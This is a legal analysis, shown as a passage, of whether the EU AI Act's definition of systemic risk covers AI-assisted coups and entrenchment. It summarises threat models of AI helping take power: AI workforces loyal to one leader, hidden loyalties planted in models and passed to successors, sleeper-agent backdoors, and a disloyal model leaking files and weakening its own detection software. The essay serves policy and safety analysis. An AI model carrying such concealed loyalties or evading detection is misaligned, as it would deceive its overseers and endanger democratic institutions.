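# Does the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk cover AI-assisted seizures of power?

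## The definition and why its reach matters

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires the makers of the most capable AI models to look for "systemic risk" in those models and to reduce what they find. Article 3(65) defines the term. The question is whether that definition covers the danger that a model could help a faction seize control of a state, or help people already in power make themselves impossible to remove.

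Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition, which does not mention coups. A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' wide reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, "public security", "fundamental rights" or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the maker of a model through the companies that build on it to the people who use the result.

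The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has many conditions, and an AI-assisted coup could fail any of them, even though it seems like something the definition should cover. Whether it is covered determines what some very large companies have to test for.

Most of the other terms also come from Article 3. A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can competently do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short research note, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. A model still in research or prototyping, and not yet on the market, does not count. The *provider* is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market. This applies even if the provider offers the model for free or has its head office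 outside the EU.

The *AI Office* is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises these providers. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Recitals* are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law. They explain the rules but are not rules themselves, and courts and officials use them to interpret vague rules.

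### One definition, two jobs

The definition of systemic risk helps determine which models come under the stricter rules, and it sets which risks the providers of those models must address. The only serious doubt is whether those risks include AI-assisted seizures of power.

According to the European Parliament note, the Act regulates AI systems (finished products, such as a chatbot) by the risks they pose, but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is classified as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also classify a model this way, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent in light of the criteria in Annex XIII. Nobody has to show that a model could cause any particular harm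 for it to be classified.

As a shortcut, Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are roughly single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. One chip doing a thousand trillion of these a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

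Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", presents no systemic risks. The definition matters here because the provider and the Commission need to know what a systemic risk is to make and judge that argument. If the argument fails, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model itself under Annex XIII, and the provider must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

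The 10^25 threshold has many critics. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without new legislation. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission does not seem to have changed it since.

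The dispute over the compute threshold matters little for power seizures. A higher threshold would exclude smaller models, but the models that could plausibly help someone take over a state are at the frontier, and any sensible threshold would cover them. If models trained with less compute than the threshold one day have the same abilities, the Commission can still designate them as posing systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII.

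So the makers of frontier models are normally in. What they then have to do is the practical question, and Article 55(1) sets four duties:

- They must evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing (trying on purpose to make it behave badly), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", along with the sources of those risks, whether the risks stem from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from using it.
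- They must track and report serious incidents.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Only the evaluation duty and the assess-and-mitigate duty in point (b) depend on Article 3(65). The reporting duty relies on a separate definition of "serious incident", which covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The cybersecurity duty applies whatever the risk. But incident reports come after the event, which would be too late if a coup had succeeded. Only the two duties that depend on Article 3(65) could make anyone look for the danger beforehand.

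If a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it is a systemic-risk model, whether or not power seizure counts as a systemic risk. If power seizure does count, the company must assess how much its model would help someone seize power and mitigate that risk. If it doesn't, the company can leave the subject out of its risk assessment and still comply, as long as it handles the risks that do qualify. Releasing the model as open source would not remove these duties, because the open-source exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the duties, and a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way.

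### How AI could help someone take power

*Power seizure* means that a person or small group takes control of a state by unlawful or unconstitutional means. The traditional example is army officers occupying the television station. *Entrenchment* means that people already in power remove the checks that could take it from them, such as free elections or independent courts. Each step can look legal, so entrenchment is probably harder for regulators to identify than a power seizure.

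*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a detailed account of how AI might bring either about. It starts from the premise that nobody takes or keeps power alone. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and all of those people can refuse, leak or strike. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But even a few battalions are a lot of people to talk into treason, and this has made coups harder. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

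One route to an AI-assisted seizure of power is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. An army that replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons, or a government that replaces officials with AI systems, no longer depends on people who might refuse. Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, so it does not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, but it worries about systems adopted in a hurry. In one of its scenarios, military officials facing a rival power buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has made clear which comes first when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Replacing people with loyal AI also helps a leader stay in power, because it makes surveillance and censorship easier and a general strike loses its force once machines can do the strikers' jobs.

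Another is the *hidden loyalty*, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group, which someone has trained into a model. Forethought compares such a model to a human spy and thinks that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here. A chief executive could replace staff with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would build the loyalty into its successors, some of which would eventually run military hardware. No human besides the executive would need to know. Researchers have already built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them, but these laboratory demonstrations fall far short of a secretly loyal military force.

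Exclusive access is another risk. If only a handful of executives or officials can use the best models, they alone have vast amounts of expert help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could develop weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack autonomous systems the military already fields. They could also get much better advice on carrying out a traditional coup or slowly eroding democracy, including on legal gaps in the constitution's safeguards. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties easier to create, since the same models can help plant them where outsiders will not find them.

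Forethought was writing in April 2025 about AI that did not yet exist. It assumes systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, with capabilities "far beyond those we see today". Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties also become a danger only once governments and armies have put AI in important roles. Forethought says the danger is smaller where several developers have similar capabilities. The argument does not require an AI that escapes human control, because an obedient model would serve a plotter very well.

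Forethought wants governments to use regulation and other means to make developers guard against all this, and its proposed measures include auditing models for hidden loyalties. Article 55 might already require something similar if power seizure is a systemic risk, but the fit is awkward. Article 55 has providers assess their own models, and with hidden loyalties or exclusive access, the provider's own leadership may be the problem. A model that executives keep to themselves may never reach the EU market. Article 2(3) also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. This puts much of the robot-army scenario outside the Act, although the exemption covers AI systems and Article 55 binds the providers of models.

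### The law in force in December 2026

The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026. The amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Anyone relying on the 2024 text therefore has to check whether the amendment changed the provisions on systemic risk.

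The amendments that the European Union adopted leave the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), unchanged, along with Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII. In Article 3, they rewrite point 14, on safety components, and insert two definitions of smaller companies. The list of amendments has no entries between Article 50(7) and Article 56(6). Among the annexes, it changes I and VIII and adds XIV. The wording of Article 3(65) in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the original, matches Osborne Clarke's amended version exactly.

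The Omnibus made targeted repairs to other parts of the Act, largely to deadlines, paperwork and supervision. Its recitals don't address what systemic risk covers, so lawmakers' decision to leave the definition unchanged is little evidence of how they interpret it.

The definition's reach matters more because the Omnibus postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as law enforcement and hiring. The National Law Review reported that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and those inside products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, while the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. The Act's bans already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, and none of them is about taking power, although the bans on social scoring and on most live facial recognition by police would deny an entrenching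 government some useful tools. Article 55 is therefore the part of the Act that matters now for a model that could help someone plot to seize power.

The Commission has also been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

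## What the words of the definition require

Article 3(65) is a single sentence, and most of the difficulty lies in how its parts attach to each other. The definition requires a significant impact on the Union market, which can be due either to the models' reach or to negative effects on interests such as public security and fundamental rights. Even if a coup damages both of those interests, that harm alone does not make the risk systemic.

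In the English text that AGORA reproduces, the main noun is "a risk", and three conditions follow it:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- It, or something about it, can "be propagated at scale across the value chain".

A risk must meet all of the definition's conditions. The list of protected interests is part of the market condition and follows the words "due to", so harm to those interests matters as a cause of the significant impact on the Union market. The impact may result either from actual or foreseeable harm of this kind or from the models' reach across many people and businesses. Harm that does not affect the Union market does not count, however severe it is.

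The comma before "or due to" in the English text leaves a little room for a broader reading, in which harmful effects would make a risk systemic even without a significant impact on the Union market. The French and German versions rule that reading out. In the French text from the Council of the EU, a single "en raison de" ("because of") governs both the reach and the harmful effects, so the harmful effects, like the reach, must be a cause of the market impact. In the German text, which appears in Ukrow's (2025) commentary on the Act, *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, both causes come before the words for "has significant effects on the Union market", and each has to lead to those effects. The European Commission seems to read the definition the same way. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) at one point paraphrase systemic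 risks as those that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the Union market, omitting the definition's list of interests.

Ukrow points out that "systemic risk" appeared in none of the lists of definitions that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament brought to their final negotiations. The negotiators probably wrote the definition late and in a hurry, so its wording is unlikely to be polished.

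### Why the list of interests is the easy part

The five interests on the list are joined by "or", so harm to one is enough, and a power seizure would normally damage several. Soldiers in the streets endanger people's safety. Rulers who took office by force have to stop others from reporting on them, marching against them or taking them to court, which restricts the rights to expression, assembly and a fair hearing in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 1(1) of the Act also counts democracy and the rule of law among the Charter rights that it aims to protect. The overthrow of a government clearly affects "the society as a whole". Public security has a technical meaning in the case law of the Court of Justice, but whether a coup fits that meaning hardly matters, because it would plainly harm other interests on the list.

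Showing that the definition covers entrenchment takes a little more argument, because the steps can be small and lawful. The definition covers effects rather than acts, so it applies to the loss of independent courts whether that takes one night or six years. This holds even if a government replaces one judge at a time and no single replacement looks like an attack on society.

Article 3(65) covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so it can apply even though no AI-assisted coup has happened yet. The effects could still count if the plotters broke the provider's terms of use, because nothing in the article limits harmful effects to those of proper use. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use against the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. That definition applies to AI systems and not strictly to models, but it shows that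 the lawmakers thought a provider could foresee misuse.

So a provider that wanted to leave coups out of its risk assessment would do better to argue about the definition's other conditions than about the list.

### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

To count as systemic under the Act, a risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. It is unclear how AI-assisted seizures of power could meet this requirement, since officers plotted coups long before computers existed, and an outdated chatbot can already explain how some of them did it.

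*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares how EU laws use the term and finds at least three possible meanings of "specific".

The narrowest is a *category reading*, under which the type of risk must be one that only the most advanced models create. Help with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and disinformation would each be a type of risk. But older models already pose all three to some degree, so this reading would exclude most of the risks that people worry about.

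Under a *level reading*, older models may pose the same type of risk, but the most advanced models must make it significantly larger. Hacker and colleagues give the example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If an older model offers a would-be attacker a little help and the most advanced models offer much more, the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

The loosest reading, the *presence reading*, requires only that the risk come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if many other models have them too. Producing text would count as such a capability, so almost anything that can go wrong with a chatbot could be a systemic risk.

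Hacker and colleagues adopt the level reading, although they would like the law to be wider than they think it is. One of their reasons is that Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If risk is a quantity, it makes sense to ask whether frontier models have more of it. Recital 110, which links systemic risks to growing capabilities, also supports the level reading. Against the presence reading, they note that Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmark results and training compute, neither of which is needed to establish that a model has a basic capability such as writing a paragraph. They also note that the Code of Practice lists advanced capabilities, such as those for cyber offence, and that the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as ones that only the most advanced models have.

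The word "specific" is the weak point of the level reading. In ordinary English, a risk specific to frontier models is found only with them, so it is a stretch to include risks that those models merely increase. The Commission's paraphrase, which refers to risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", sounds closer to the category reading. But the category reading would exclude cyber offence and harmful manipulation, because older models can help with both, and the Code of Practice tells every signatory to assess them. A reading that puts the Code's own main risks outside the Act is implausible, and the level reading is the narrowest one that includes them.

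### The three readings applied to an invented plot

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A group of officers wants to overthrow the government of a Member State. Their plot has a 2% chance of success without AI, 3% with an older model helping them plan, and 9% with a frontier model. A successful coup has a severity of 100, in arbitrary units. Article 3(2) gives no formula for combining probability and severity, but Hacker and colleagues treat risk as the product of the two, which is the obvious choice. The risk is then 2 without AI, 3 with the older model and 9 with the frontier model.

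Under the category reading, this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider need not analyse it further. The older model already raises the officers' chances by one percentage point, so frontier models are not the only ones that help with coups. Under the level reading, the risk is specific because it is three times as large with the frontier model as with the older one. It is also specific under the presence reading, because the officers rely on planning and writing, which the most advanced models can do. The presence reading does not require a comparison with the older model.

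The result depends heavily on how good the older model is. The table keeps the other two figures fixed and changes only that one.

| Invented case | No AI | Older model | Frontier model | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model is useless to plotters | 2% | 2% | 9% | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Older model helps a little | 2% | 3% | 9% | Not specific | Specific | Specific |
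| Older model helps almost as much | 2% | 8% | 9% | Not specific | Not specific | Specific |

A 9% chance of a coup is as dangerous in the bottom row as in the other rows, yet under the level reading the provider of the frontier model could leave it out. Hacker and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, a risk is not systemic if the most advanced and the less advanced models pose it to roughly the same degree, even when it is high in absolute terms.

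The probability of harm under Article 3(2) also depends on how likely people are to attempt a coup, as well as on their chances of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers with an older model attempt a coup in 1% of years, and officers with a frontier model do so in 2% of years because a plot that needs fewer accomplices looks more feasible. If 3% of attempts succeed with the older model and 9% with the frontier model, the yearly probability of a successful coup rises from 3 in 10,000 (1% × 3%) to 18 in 10,000 (2% × 9%). This is a sixfold increase, compared with a threefold increase in the success rate alone.

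Severity can change too. Suppose the frontier model leaves the officers' chances of success at 3%, but once in power they replace reluctant civil servants with AI systems that obey them, making the new regime three times as hard to remove. If severity rises from 100 to 300 as a result, the risk again goes from 3 to 9. Someone who tests only whether a model helps with the takeover would miss this increase in severity, which is the part of the calculation that matters most for entrenchment.

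However, the intelligence service can use the frontier model too. If it catches more plots, the officers' 9% might fall to 4%, and the difference between 4% and 3% is not obviously significant. A provider could fairly make this argument, because the definition of risk concerns harm that occurs, not help that somebody receives. The argument is weaker if the plotters have better models than the people guarding against them, a concern Forethought calls exclusive access.

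If the provider's safeguards make the model refuse to help with coups, the officers may be back at 2%. Hacker and colleagues think that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not present systemic risk. The European Commission disagrees. Under its guidelines, a provider cannot escape the systemic-risk class by pointing to mitigations, because the model "still poses systemic risks" that the provider must keep assessing. On this view, 9% is the right figure to use in the example even if the model as sold would refuse.

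The hardest practical problem is choosing which older model to compare the new one with. If successive generations give the officers a 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% chance of success, the newest model raises the risk by less than a third compared with the previous one, but triples it compared with the oldest. A provider that always compared its new model with its last one might never find a significant increase, even as the risk kept rising. It is better to compare the new model with one outside the most advanced group, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by reference to that group. This comparison still shifts over time, because the Commission expects the threshold for "high-impact" to rise. Once every less advanced model gives the officers a 9% chance and the best models give them 10%, the risk is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving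 target problem" and consider it a defect of the Act.

Power seizure may therefore pass or fail the level reading, depending on the facts. Hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) fit that reading poorly. Hacker and colleagues cite hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the later GPT-4, so the risk seems to shrink as models improve. They find only "a narrow road" to calling it systemic, which is that better models may make their errors more convincing. The risk from coup planning grows as models improve, because planning a coup takes strategy, technical skill and persuasion, and more capable models are generally better at all three. In this respect it looks more like help with biological weapons than like hallucination.

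### "A significant impact on the Union market"

Under Article 3(65), the test for a coup is its effect on a market, even though a coup is a political event. Hacker and colleagues describe two ways to interpret this test.

On the *economic reading*, an impact on the Union market is an impact on commerce, such as trade, investment, prices or jobs. The history of the term supports this reading. "Systemic risk" comes from finance, and the EU's 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of financial disruption that could seriously harm "the internal market and the real economy". The AI Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also supports this reading, because it allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works.

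The *constitutional reading* treats the Union market as a legal construction, made up of buyers and sellers but also of the rights, courts and rules they need to trade across borders. Hacker and colleagues trace this view of markets to the economic historian Karl Polanyi. If fundamental rights are part of the Union market, an attack on them is an impact on the market, even if nobody loses money. Hacker and colleagues add that the Act covers much more than commerce and that Article 1(1) makes the protection of fundamental rights one of its aims.

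If colonels took over a mid-sized Member State, people there could no longer rely on the courts to protect their rights. On the constitutional reading, that would almost settle the question from the first day. The economic reading requires evidence of economic effects, but these would be easy to find. Investors would pull out, depositors would rush to withdraw their money, and neighbouring countries might close their borders. A company from another Member State would stop selling there because it could no longer count on a local judge to enforce EU law against a friend of the new rulers. All of this would disrupt trade within the EU, and it would be strange to call the impact insignificant.

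The two readings lead to different conclusions when the seizure is quiet or the country is small. A government that captures the electoral commission and the constitutional court but leaves businesses alone could avoid affecting any economic figure for years. Under the economic reading, a provider could conclude that this has no significant impact on the Union market. It might conclude the same even about a violent coup in a country as small as Malta. Under the constitutional reading, a Member State without honest elections or independent courts damages the market whatever its growth rate or size.

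The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) sets no minimum number of affected countries. By contrast, Article 3(61) requires a "widespread infringement" of EU law to have effects in several Member States. A takeover of a single state can therefore qualify as a systemic risk if its impact on the Union market is large enough.

Under the constitutional reading, every serious violation of fundamental rights is automatically an impact on the market. The words "having a significant impact on the Union market" then add nothing to the list that follows them, which is an obvious weakness because lawyers distrust readings that make words redundant. Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording is "not conclusive" and that "a separate market impact needs to be shown". They also want the Commission or the lawmakers to clarify that the impact need not be purely economic, and they want the lawmakers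 to eventually delete the phrase. Neither step would be necessary if the constitutional reading were secure.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law based on Article 114, makes very large online platforms assess systemic risks, including risks to elections and public security, but does not require those risks to affect the market. This weakens one argument for the economic reading, because it shows that Article 114 did not force lawmakers to mention the market. But lawmakers then did mention it in the AI Act, and that difference may be deliberate, which would support the economic reading.

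When Hacker and colleagues apply the AI Act to particular risks, they rely on economic effects rather than the constitutional reading. They argue that large-scale discrimination affects the Union market because biased hiring tools match people to the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. For climate damage, they cite economic work by the European Central Bank. Anyone arguing that power seizure is a systemic risk would do well to show economic effects too. Ukrow's commentary suggests that this need not be difficult, because Ukrow accepts that a significant effect on the market can follow from harm to the listed interests and asks for no separate economic proof.

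The other possible cause of a market impact is the models' reach. Under Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designating models, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Ukrow applies this presumption to the definition of systemic risk as well. If that is right, any popular frontier model meets the market condition almost automatically, whether or not a coup is involved.

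But Annex XIII concerns the impact of a model, while Article 3(65) concerns the impact of a risk. If a handful of colonels use a chatbot to help them seize power, the damage they do doesn't depend on whether 10,000 companies use the same chatbot to write invoices. Reach is a natural cause of the impact only where the danger comes from the model being widely used, as it would if a model used by half the public sector had a hidden loyalty. For an ordinary plot, the argument that the definition applies has to rest on the harm the plot would do.

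### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The definition's closing words, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", may be its worst written. In English, "that" could refer to the risk, to its impact on the market, or to the harmful effects on health, rights and the other interests listed. Hacker and colleagues quote the sentence with an "and" before "that", which makes "that" refer to the risk, but the official English text has no "and".

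French grammar gives a clear answer. The French version has "pouvant être propagé", and "propagé" is masculine singular. "Incidence", the word for the market impact, is feminine and would need "propagée". "Effets", the harmful effects, is plural and would need "propagés". "Risque" is masculine singular, so in French it is the risk that must be able to spread. (Strictly, "marché", the market, would fit too, but a market cannot spread along a value chain.)

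The German grammar is also clear but leads to a different reading, in which the effects on the Union market must be able to spread. The clause "die sich in großem Umfang ... verbreiten können" has a plural verb, so it cannot refer to the singular "Risiko" (risk). The closest plural noun before it is "Auswirkungen" (effects). Ukrow reads the clause this way, writing that the effects on the market, positive or negative, must have the potential to spread.

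All language versions of an EU law are equally binding. When they conflict, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose and general scheme of the law, rather than choosing the clearest version or the reading most versions share. On that basis, the French version is better supported. The other two conditions describe the risk, and the duty in Article 55 is to assess and mitigate risks, so it is natural to read this condition as describing the risk too. The German text may also be less reliable. Ukrow notes that it uses one term for "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3 and another in Article 51, and, after comparing it with the English and French texts, attributes the difference to an editorial slip.

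Under the definition, whatever spreads must spread in a particular direction. Hacker and colleagues describe propagation under the AI Act as "vertical", down the value chain, and contrast it with the Digital Services Act, where harmful content spreads "horizontally" from one user to another. A mutiny that spreads from one garrison to the next is spreading horizontally, so that spread does not count toward meeting the definition.

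A single plot therefore fits the definition badly. A general and six colonels might plan a coup with the help of a frontier model, using an ordinary subscription. If the market impact must spread along the value chain, as in the German text, their plot seems to fall outside the definition. A coup damages the market through banks, borders and courts, and the companies that build products on the model play no part in it. If the harmful effects must spread along the chain, a reading the English text allows, the plot still seems to fall outside the definition, because soldiers, rather than those companies, do the harm.

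The French version is easier to satisfy. A risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and here the model's ability to help plotters raises the probability. That ability does pass down the value chain. A company that builds a legal research tool or a coding assistant on the model passes on much of it unless someone blocks it, and other plotters might get their help from that product. On this view, the provider should ask whether the capacity to assist coups can spread through products, not whether a single coup can.

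A comparison with biological weapons supports this approach. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is also a single user with a single plot, and the pathogen may spread from person to person but not through software companies. Yet the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess the risk of such weapons, and Hacker and colleagues use them as their example of a risk that qualifies. If a lone attacker's misuse could never meet the propagation condition, biological weapons would not be a systemic risk, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. A dangerous capability must therefore be able to meet the condition by passing into downstream products, and it is hard to see why help with a coup should be treated differently.

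Ukrow also reads the condition loosely, but by a different argument. If the condition were too strict, Ukrow argues, the rules on systemic risk would lose their practical effect. One way to relax it, which Ukrow attributes to another legal scholar, Wendehorst, is to look at effects on individual levels of the chain, or at whether the harm touches several of the listed interests. Ukrow rejects this approach because the German text refers to the "entire" value chain. Instead, Ukrow argues that anyone applying the definition should *presume* that the potential to spread exists once the other conditions hold. The word "can" supports this, since it requires only potential. Ukrow adds that this gives the Commission considerable discretion when it designates a model. On this reading, the condition hardly ever excludes anything, much as the market condition loses its force on the constitutional reading.

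A flaw that many products inherit meets the definition without such a generous reading. Hacker and colleagues describe how, when hundreds of applications depend on one model, a bias in the model reappears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. A hidden loyalty spreads the same way. Once planted, it turns up in every product that runs on the model, from a ministry's drafting assistant to a police force's search tool. The risk and its harmful effects spread down the value chain, and so does the damage to the market, as each buyer discovers that it cannot trust what it bought. A hidden loyalty therefore meets the definition in its French, German and English versions, as long as the model is on sale. A model that executives keep for themselves has no downstream products through which anything could spread.

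But the hidden loyalty less clearly meets the specificity requirement. People can plant concealed behaviour in quite modest models, so the category reading would exclude it. The level reading can include it, because what a disloyal model can do depends on how capable it is. A weak chatbot that secretly favours a minister can add some flattery to its answers, but a frontier model with the same loyalty, working unsupervised for days inside a government's computer systems, could pass on confidential files, hide complaints and weaken the software that is supposed to detect it.

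## What the recitals and the lawmakers say

The wording of Article 3(65) could cover AI-assisted power seizures but does not settle whether they count. Lawmakers gave examples of systemic risk in recital 110, including "negative effects on democratic processes". The overthrow of an elected government surely fits that description. But recitals are not binding, and most of recital 110 concerns other dangers.

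### Recital 110

According to *Recital 110*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the official text, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A provider therefore cannot leave coups out of its risk assessment just because the list does not name them. The recital also explicitly mentions democratic processes, while Article 3(65) covers democracy only indirectly, through "fundamental rights" and "the society as a whole".

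The phrase "democratic processes" fits entrenchment well. A government that postpones an election or bars its main rival from standing has harmed a democratic process, even if every step was legal. The phrase fits the capture of a constitutional court less well, because few people would call a trial a democratic process.

Under the recital, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". This matters for hidden loyalties because someone plants them during training, before the model is released. The recital also lists "the potential to remove guardrails" as a factor that influences systemic risk, which supports the Commission's view that a provider must keep assessing risks that its safeguards are supposed to contain. The officers in the earlier example still have a 9% chance of success if they can remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon.

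The recital then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified "so far", beginning with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Officers who use a chatbot to plan a coup are intentionally misusing it, and the recital doesn't limit which purposes count as misuse. A hidden loyalty is harder to classify, because the executive who plants it is building the product rather than misusing it, and the model then does what that executive intends. But the behaviour is unintended for everyone else who relies on the model, so the recital probably covers it too.

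The rest of these dangers mostly concern things other than coups. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and bias. Democracy comes up again only as something that disinformation and breaches of privacy might threaten. A provider's lawyer could fairly argue that the negotiators were thinking of fake videos in the week before an election rather than coups, and they probably were. Even so, these items cover parts of a power seizure. Plotters might hack a ministry or shut down the phone network, and a regime that uses AI to watch its opponents harms privacy in a way that threatens democratic values. The items don't cover help with strategy and recruitment, so there the argument for coverage has to rely on the phrases "intentional misuse" and "democratic processes".

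The recital ends with the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". A coup fits this fairly well. It often starts with a single event, such as the arrest of a prime minister, and succeeds if garrisons and ministries then submit one after another. Harm to a country should also qualify if harm to a city does. Still, "up to an entire city" is an odd way to describe the fall of a government and sounds more like a description of an industrial accident, such as an explosion at a chemical plant.

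The chain reaction is more useful for interpreting the requirement that a risk can propagate "across the value chain". A disaster that spreads through a city does not pass through the companies that build products on a model, yet the lawmakers evidently thought that such a risk could be systemic. This favours the looser reading, under which only the dangerous capability has to pass into downstream products.

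### Recital 111 and the aims in Article 1(1)

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* sets out which models to classify as presenting systemic risks, namely those with high-impact capabilities or a reach that gives them a significant impact on the internal market. It gives no examples of harm, so it does not directly show whether the definition covers coups. It does say that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". That fits the requirement that a risk be specific to those capabilities, and it weakens the presence reading, under which almost any capability of a frontier model would qualify. The recital also says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, so a provider that finds no coup-planning capability before release has a reason to check again afterwards.

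Article 1(1) carries more authority because it is one of the Act's operative provisions. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and Charter rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The reference to democracy fills a gap in the Charter, which guarantees a vote in European and municipal elections but has no equivalent article for national elections, the ones that matter most to people plotting to seize power. The reference to the rule of law covers the capture of courts, which "democratic processes" might leave out.

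However, Article 1(1) imposes no duty on anyone. It also refers to the harmful effects of AI *systems*, whereas Article 55 binds the providers of models. This mismatch is a minor problem, because Article 1(2) lists rules on general-purpose models as part of the Act, and it would be strange if those rules had a different purpose from the rest. A court could use Article 1(1) to choose between two plausible readings of Article 3(65), such as the economic and constitutional readings of "a significant impact on the Union market", but not to remove the requirement of such an impact. A provider could also cite Article 1(1) in support of the economic reading, because it lists the internal market first.

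### How much weight a recital carries

*Nilsson & Ors* (1998) is one of the European Court of Justice's leading judgments on recitals. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that Sweden regarded as genetically defective. An EU directive stopped Member States from blocking the use of semen from bulls that another Member State had tested and accepted. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble nevertheless allowed national exceptions. The Court held that it did not, because a preamble "has no binding legal force" and nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions.

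In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a German company had exported cheese to Yugoslavia and collected an export refund. Customs officials later demanded the money back on the ground that the cheese was meant for processing. The German court noticed a recital suggesting that refunds were only for cheese meant for direct consumption. The European Court of Justice ruled that the recital could not exclude the cheese. It repeated the rule from *Nilsson* and added that a preamble cannot justify reading a provision "in a manner clearly contrary to" its wording. The company was entitled to the refund if the cheese matched one of the listed product codes.

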